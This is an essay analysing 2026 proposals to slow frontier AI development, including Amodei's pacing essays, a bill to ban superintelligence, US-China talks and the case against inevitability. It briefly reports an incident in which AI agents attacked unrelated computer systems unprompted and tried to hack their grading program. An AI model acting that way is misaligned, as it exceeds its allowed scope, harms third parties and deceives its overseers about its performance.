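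In February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same. By June he was complaining about the slowness of political institutions, which he compared in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. He pointed out that AI models, which could hardly write a usable line of code four years earlier, now did most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

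In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society might need "the option to buy time". They asked the American government to support international work on the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

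The statement by AI company employees asked for the means to slow down, without committing them to use those means. News reports made the request sound stronger, as in ABC7 Los Angeles' headline *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Some employees went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", because nobody was willing to stop alone.

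The signatories wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Opponents of regulation cite the same pressure to conclude that slowing down is pointless, but the signatories concluded that everyone needed a way to slow down together. The signatories' conclusion is the better one in an assurance game, where each party prefers to slow down if the others do, provided that someone can build the tools to coordinate it.

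### The proposals of September and November

On 12 September Amodei called for an actual slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, while insisting that this did not mean halting training or technical progress. He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever others did.
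2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

The only unconditional promise is to allow inspection. A company that admits evaluators can keep developing AI as fast as before, but its competitors would have some way to know whether it was keeping a later promise to slow down. His precedent was bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee.

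Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He noted that less severe incidents had occurred at other companies, including his own.

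Other company leaders soon supported him, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). By late September, the Associated Press was listing Altman and Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, with Amodei among the industry figures at odds with President Trump over government oversight.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) named five elements of a possible federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. He added, in passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that states should mostly be free to go further than the federal law, and that a company that complied with it should still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness.

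In the same essay he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the third. Only the first reason bears on whether a pause is feasible, and it assumes that authoritarian states would not join. The other two are about whether a pause is desirable.

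Amodei's own proposals make the word "infeasible" harder to defend. A law that prevents full recursive self-improvement would be technological restraint, since it would stop companies from doing something they think they may soon be able to do. Enforcing it would take evaluators inside the companies and an agreed measure of progress, and a government with both would have much of what it needed to enforce a pause at home. The remaining obstacle is China, and Amodei thinks coordination with China is worth attempting. He can consistently hold that a limit is easier to agree on than a halt because the parties give up less, but that difference makes a pause harder to get without making it impossible.

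The proposals drew criticism from both sides. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reported for the conservative magazine National Review that they had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Mowshowitz, a blogger who wants much more caution, supported most of the legislative ideas but objected to the strategy behind them. Anthropic tries to lead the field so that others will copy its safety practices, but he argues that this also pushes competitors to race towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes part of the point, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

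On 7 December Amodei said his staff had turned the framework into legislative text after some congressional offices asked for it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He said they had gone beyond their task and that he had not read the result. The offices' request is relevant to Leach's worry about an industry that shapes how legislators think.

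### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders changed his position more than any executive did. In a video from October 2025, he more or less took the arrival of AI for granted and proposed a shorter working week. By March 2026 he had drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public. Its first finding cites warnings from "leading experts and industry leaders", using the companies' own statements as an argument for restraining them.

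On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements against developing superintelligence anywhere, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

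The ban would cover more than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most researchers would call an AI that only matches people artificial general intelligence, and several companies say their purpose is to build it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), published three weeks later, describes a somewhat narrower version that refers to systems that exceed human ability. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison.

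Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. The bill had poor prospects in a Republican Congress. Cappelletti reports that one of the main arguments against sweeping restrictions was that China would continue while the United States slowed down. Sanders did not deny this, but answered that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and that "we can do that again now".

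### The White House, Beijing and Geneva

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that artificial intelligence would be renamed "super intelligence". A week later he ordered federal agencies to adopt the new term. The change could make a ban on superintelligence sound like a ban on every chatbot.

On the day of that order, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a single page that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The accord also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting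 responsibility for safety.

The administration has not treated AI as uncontrollable. Its promise not to "stifle" the technology was a choice, which it defended mostly by citing AI's benefits and American dominance. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington the week before the accord, it also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline does not restrain either country, but it suggests that both governments thought some agreement on AI was possible.

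Official Chinese warnings about AI were becoming stronger. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is evidence against the claim that Beijing does not take the danger seriously. It is much weaker evidence that China would slow down, because a government can warn of the danger and keep building, as American companies do.

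On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported that experts would have two years to write a text, and that governments had not decided whether it would be legally binding. The United States had wanted a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Both optimists and sceptics about restraining AI can cite these talks, since countries with an obvious military interest did agree to begin, but reaching that point took far longer than the next 6 to 12 months, the period Amodei was worried about.

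### Why the statements changed

The summer's incidents, the most obvious explanation, probably gave people who were already worried a reason to speak and an audience that would listen, much as the would-be cloners did in 2001. Amodei cites one incident at length, and Common Dreams linked the Sanders bill to a series of "breakout" events involving AI agents. But Sanders had proposed his data centre moratorium in March, and the employees' July statement mentions no incident, although news coverage connected the two.

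Growing capabilities explain more, since the automation of AI research is the only reason given in both the employees' statement and Amodei's September essay. They push people towards restraint when those people also think the technology is dangerous, which fits the race model by Abraham and colleagues. But the same progress made the White House keener to press ahead.

Amodei also gives an explanation unrelated to rivals. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers would have learned little about those risks by studying them. He says current models are a gold mine for safety research, and even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This argument is reasonable, but it does not explain his position in January, when he described slowing down as untenable rather than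 useless.

There is less evidence that leaders had come to expect restraint from one another. In November Amodei was still warning that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed the July statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Once the chief scientists of rival companies have signed the same statement, each knows that the others are worried and that the others know this too. Other leaders joined Amodei within days of his September essay, as Granovetter's threshold model would predict if some had been waiting for others to speak first. They had also all just read about the same incidents, though, and might have spoken up anyway.

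Self-interest may have been part of the motive. Limiting the pace of AI development favors whichever company is ahead when the limit takes effect, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic was also preparing to go public at a valuation that might exceed $2 trillion, and its prospectus included a warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But asking for regulation annoyed an administration with great power over the company, and a firm concerned only with its share price could have stayed quiet.

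The companies' actions changed less than their statements. OpenAI released a new flagship model on the day Sanders announced his ban, and on the day of the White House accord it presented products meant to make AI more independent. Altman did say that OpenAI would delay its sale of shares until it could "make confident safety decisions", and Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. None of this required a company to hold back a model while a competitor released one, which is the step the companies say they can't take alone.

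The condition they attach most often is government action, which may soon be easier to meet, although Trump could still veto an AI bill. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders have joined the calls for a bill.

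## Whether AI strategy should assume that development cannot be stopped

Governments, companies and campaigners have to decide how much effort to put into slowing advanced AI. The argument for putting in none has four steps:

1. Someone will build advanced AI whatever we do.
2. If we hold back, we change only who builds it.
3. It is better for careful developers to lead than careless ones.
4. We should therefore put our effort into steering AI, not stopping it.

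Few people spell out all four parts of the argument, but some of the parts are common. In his January essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei called the coming transition "both turbulent and inevitable". House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

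### Who "we" are, and who controls the chips

Whether someone will build advanced AI "whatever we do" depends on who "we" are. An engineer, or one company among several, can say it with some confidence, but the American and Chinese governments together cannot. Nearly all the leading developers answer to one or the other, so the two governments would be predicting their own behaviour.

Governments can also limit what others can build. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells the machines needed to print the finest circuits on them. A coalition that included both countries and the United States could restrict how many chips anyone else gets. *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Clark, summarises a research agenda on pacing AI that explains why chips are easier to control than software. Only one developer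 can use a chip at a time, so a government can monitor, tax or redirect it. A model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, are harder to control because anyone can easily copy them.

But control over chips weakens with time. China is building its own chip industry, and researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the cost of reaching a given capability fell by two thirds each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $12 million in four years, which thousands of companies could afford. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) treats the Chinese company DeepSeek's January 2025 model release as confirmation that neither country can keep a lasting monopoly, because the model matched Western ones at a fraction of the cost.

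Open-weight models are a further difficulty because anyone can download their weights, so nobody can recall a model after its release. Like Dally's remark about the genie, this argument is stronger for existing models than for future ones.

The case for inevitability is therefore much stronger over decades than over the next few years. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of one proposed slowdown, reports that the plan assumes it would take about ten years for anyone to secretly assemble enough computing power. It could take much less time, but even a few years would be useful if researchers used them well.

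### How much delay a partial halt buys

Suppose American companies stop two years short of some dangerous capability, while Chinese companies, six months behind, carry on. As in the earlier example of the leading laboratory, the delay equals the lead if nothing else changes, so the capability arrives in 30 months instead of 24.

The Chinese companies' speed might change, though. Some of their progress may come from copying the leaders, for instance by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If they worked at half their former speed without the leaders to copy, the 30 months would become 60 and the delay would be three years. If they instead hired the idle American researchers and worked a quarter faster, the capability would arrive in 24 months and the halt would cause no delay.

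It is hard to say which is more likely. Simon Willison reports on his weblog that Anthropic has called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations", which suggests that followers learn a good deal from leaders. Once followers catch up, they have less to copy, but they also have no one ahead of them to copy from.

A halt by one country might therefore delay AI a great deal or hardly at all, and anyone who claims that it would change only who builds AI needs evidence of how much the followers depend on that country. But even if a partial halt delays AI, it has a serious weakness. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment points out that the world still faces almost as much risk if one major developer refuses to join (Leicht and Singer 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). Chips can also keep getting cheaper during a pause, so developers might quickly make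 up some of the lost time when it ends.

### What a lead is good for

The argument for having careful developers in front is that a company with a lead has time to work on safety. A careful company in third place would fall further behind if it tested its model thoroughly, and it would have little influence over industry standards either way.

But a lead does not by itself make a developer careful. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that in September the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". One resignation does not settle how careful either company is, but it does show that someone who had worked at both did not think Anthropic had earned its stronger reputation for caution.

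A developer also has to be willing to use up its lead. A developer six months ahead can spend at most six months on extra testing before a rival catches up, and it has to know how big its lead is. If Mowshowitz is right that being in front makes the others hurry, the lead may also shrink when the developer needs it.

This creates a problem for the wider argument, because a lead reduces danger mainly if the leader slows down at the critical moment, which is a form of restraint. Someone who defends racing on this ground assumes that a company or country can hold back under intense competitive pressure, at least for a few months. If one can, that raises the question of whether two could do it together for longer.

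### From a forecast to a plan

Some effort may be better spent on trying to slow AI development than on steering it, even if advanced AI will probably arrive soon whatever anyone does. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent without a slowdown and 5 per cent with one, and a campaign would raise the chance of a slowdown from zero to 10 per cent. The campaign would then lower the risk by one percentage point. Although it would probably fail, it would be a better use of the money and effort than safety research that lowered the risk by half a point, but a worse use than research that lowered it by two points.

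These numbers are invented, but they show what the disagreement should be about. Someone who says that AI cannot be stopped has set the campaign's chance of success at zero and so never has to compare it with anything, but that comparison is still necessary if a slowdown is only unlikely.

The two kinds of work also overlap, since a government would need many of the same tools to regulate AI as to pause it. Defenders of steering can reply that political attention is scarcer than money, and that a group demanding a halt may lose its influence over the rules that companies would accept. These are good reasons for different groups to specialise, but weaker reasons for a government to do so, because it can do both kinds of work.

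### How AI differs from the precedents

In a 2022 Verfassungsblog essay, Maas listed features that seem to have helped countries give up technologies on their own. In some cases, the technology took many steps to build, with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way. In others, a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked the technology. Maas judged these features absent or weaker in AI.

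He is even more clearly right about profits now than when he wrote. Each new AI model earns money that helps pay for the next, while a half-finished supersonic airliner earned nothing and Congress could end the project by refusing one more payment. No single institution has that control over AI. Public aversion has changed more since then. Most Americans now tell pollsters that they want AI to slow down, but many of them also use it and may resist losing a product they like, whereas nobody resisted the loss of human cloning.

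AI's military value also makes the hydrogen bomb a closer precedent than biological weapons. Nixon could give up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union because he thought they were nearly useless to a nuclear power. Few generals think that of AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, attributes the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. That expectation can drive a race even if it is wrong.

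Limits on AI development are harder to verify than a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, which monitors could detect from another continent, but in some ways easier to verify than a ban on biological weapons. A data centre large enough to train an advanced model uses as much electricity as a town and shows up in satellite pictures. But outsiders cannot see what its chips are computing, and a researcher might find a better training method using only a few chips. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing AI could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

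Other features of AI favour restraint. Only a few companies in two countries can build the most advanced systems, while virtually any industrial country could have produced biological agents in 1969. These systems depend on chips whose supply can be controlled at a few points. If the pessimists are right, an uncontrolled AI would endanger its makers as much as anyone else, as mirror bacteria would. A limit on future capabilities would let people keep the AI they already have, so they would give up less than under a ban on the whole technology.

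AI's history is another reason to doubt that it follows a fixed timetable. Maas suggests that work on early neural networks, the approach behind today's models, may have been delayed by decades because attention and money went to programs that followed explicit logical rules. In the early 1990s, the American military's research agency ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. Nobody made these choices out of caution, so they are not cases of restraint, but they suggest that funding can affect when a kind of AI arrives, at least while it is still unprofitable.

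### Strategies proposed in 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals differ most in what they require rivals to believe about one another.

| Strategy | What it would do | What it assumes about rivals' expectations |
|---|---|---|
| **Treaty against superintelligence** | Limit training runs, track chips and prohibit some research | Each expects cheats to be caught in time |
| **Verified, conditional slowdown** | Let the United States and China develop AI slowly under joint rules | Each expects the other to comply while it can check |
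| **Freedom of action** | Prepare for both cooperation and competition | Expectations are uncertain and may change |
| **Racing with safeguards** | Keep the lead and manage the dangers | Each expects the others to build regardless |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes a treaty for governments that do not trust one another. It would cap the number of calculations used to train a model, and inspectors would track chips and check how they were used. It would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. The research ban is necessary because more efficient training methods would otherwise make any fixed cap obsolete, but it is also the easiest part for a government to evade. Scher and colleagues think that the treaty would be technically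 sufficient if it began today, that advances in AI could weaken it, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

The best-known plan for a slowdown is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July by the AI Futures Project, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course but does not predict it. The plan would track 98.5 per cent of chips, according to a summary. If the world had 20 million advanced chips, 300,000 would be untracked, enough for a large secret project if one government had them all. The summary also says that the verification technology would take one or two years to develop. Until it was ready, each country would have to trust the other not to use the time to get ahead.

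Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues for a similar arrangement, in which the two countries agree in advance on warning signs and enforceable brakes. This may be easier to accept than an immediate slowdown, because a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated would expect never to use the brakes. But both countries would be tempted to dispute whether a warning sign had appeared.

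RAND's "freedom of action" strategy, which Clark summarises, starts from the view that nobody yet knows which approach is best. Whether restraint is feasible is one of five questions it treats as open. The others are how near the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether one country could gain a decisive advantage, and whether governments can suppress AI programmes. Under this strategy, the United States would spend money now on AI safety, ways to verify possible agreements, modernising its security agencies, and plans for a crisis.

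This is the most sensible of the four for a government that is unsure, since it makes no irreversible bet on what China will do. But the options become less useful over time. A tool for verifying a treaty, for example, helps less once many more countries can build what the treaty forbids. RAND also describes its aim as securing American "geopolitical advantage", and officials in Beijing might reasonably see the preparations as an attempt to win. Clark compares present American policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. He is not neutral, since his company has been asking for brakes, but the comparison fits an administration that has promised not to stifle AI.

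The fullest case for competing while managing the dangers comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks published in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. Hendrycks's summary, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, describes a bitter race between governments and says voluntary industry pauses "cannot change this reality". As quoted by a critic, *Superintelligence Strategy* calls a moratorium "aspirational, but not a viable plan". The paper recommends that states strengthen themselves through AI and keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists. It also says a state seeking sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

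That last element is a kind of restraint, imposed by threats instead of agreement. If it works, governments can stop one another from building the most dangerous systems, so the strategy does not really treat AI as unstoppable. The strategy also depends on rivals reading each other correctly, since a state that sees sabotage coming might hide its project or strike first. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller would also make the AI industry more resilient, so that a country could withstand an attack or a rival's breakthrough. In the assurance game, each country would then need less confidence in the other.

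### How to talk about the race

If expectations matter this much, people who write about AI should describe them carefully. A flat claim that China will never slow down gives American officials a reason not to ask it to. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 14 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as "fear-mongering", and President Trump rejected guardrails. But less than two weeks later the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

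A dialogue falls far short of a slowdown, but "China has refused so far, and here is what might change its mind" would have been more accurate and useful than "China will never agree". Scott Singer, also of the Carnegie Endowment, thinks Beijing's position may well change if Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Conditional warnings allow for such a change, but unless they come with a believable remedy, they may only persuade each side to hurry.

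People who want a slowdown should also consider how their arguments sound abroad. Chinese experts quoted by Qi in the state-run *Global Times* saw the American calls as an attempt to contain China and preserve American dominance. They had an interest in saying so, but American advocates had made the accusation easy to make. Amodei argues for both slowing frontier development and keeping authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, and a Chinese official could understandably hear mostly the second aim. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that talk of a race leads officials to interpret even precautions as strategic moves and makes cooperation look like conceding an advantage. She recommends small steps, such as joint exercises on AI failures that one side might mistake for attacks.

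Publishing evidence that others are willing to hold back could also help, if it is true. China Focus describes a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 at which Chinese and Western researchers agreed on five red lines that AI should not cross, including copying itself without permission and helping to develop weapons. In 2025, 88 people from 11 countries signed a joint list of priorities for safety research. These agreements show that many Chinese researchers share the concern, but they are much weaker evidence that the Chinese government does. Western researchers also cannot always tell whether a Chinese colleague is speaking independently.

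The most useful evidence of willingness to stop would be a specific offer, such as "We will stop training models above this size if these four companies do the same and admit inspectors." A rival learns far more from such an offer than from a statement of concern, and whoever makes it would be embarrassed to back out. Honest reporting must also include refusals. If campaigners exaggerate a rival's willingness to stop and the rival then races ahead, officials will be slower to believe the next report.

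### The dangers of promising too much

People who reject inevitability can make the opposite mistake and describe restraint as easier than it is. A government that believed them might sign a treaty without adequate inspections, even for a technology that it could not safely give up alone. The United States signed such a treaty on biological weapons, but it could safely give those up alone. Leicht and Singer describe the practical obstacles to slowing down. Companies have not agreed whether it means limiting capabilities, computing power or the resources that go into new models. Antitrust law may prevent them from coordinating, and the science of verification is at an early stage.

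A slowdown would also do harm even if everyone complied. It would delay medical and scientific advances, and some people would die who might have lived. It could concentrate power in the companies allowed to continue or in the officials who decide when to stop. Rules may also outlast the reason for them, as the ban on supersonic flight over land did for years. The research agenda that Clark summarises therefore calls for planners to decide in advance how a pause would end. Supporters reply that a slowdown need not mean stagnation. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, and in his group's scenario the economy still roughly doubles every year. That rate is extraordinary, and if it proves far too optimistic, the harm from a slowdown will be larger relative to the growth that remains.

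Badly designed limits might drive the work into secrecy. A company barred from releasing a powerful model could still use it internally, and a government could move its best researchers to a military laboratory. Outsiders would then know less about the most dangerous systems than they do now. Rules that cover internal use and protect employees who report violations would reduce this danger but might not eliminate it. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and stayed hidden for nearly two decades.

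Hope for a treaty could also distract people from preparing for AI that arrives without one. Better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and plans for mass unemployment, would be useful whether or not anyone slows down. The same is true of preparations for restraint. *The Scramble*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that a president will one day have to make critical decisions about superintelligence in a hurry, with no time to spend years building a staff who understand verification. On that view, whether a pause is possible in a crisis will depend largely on what engineers and officials have already built, including those who never expected to use it.
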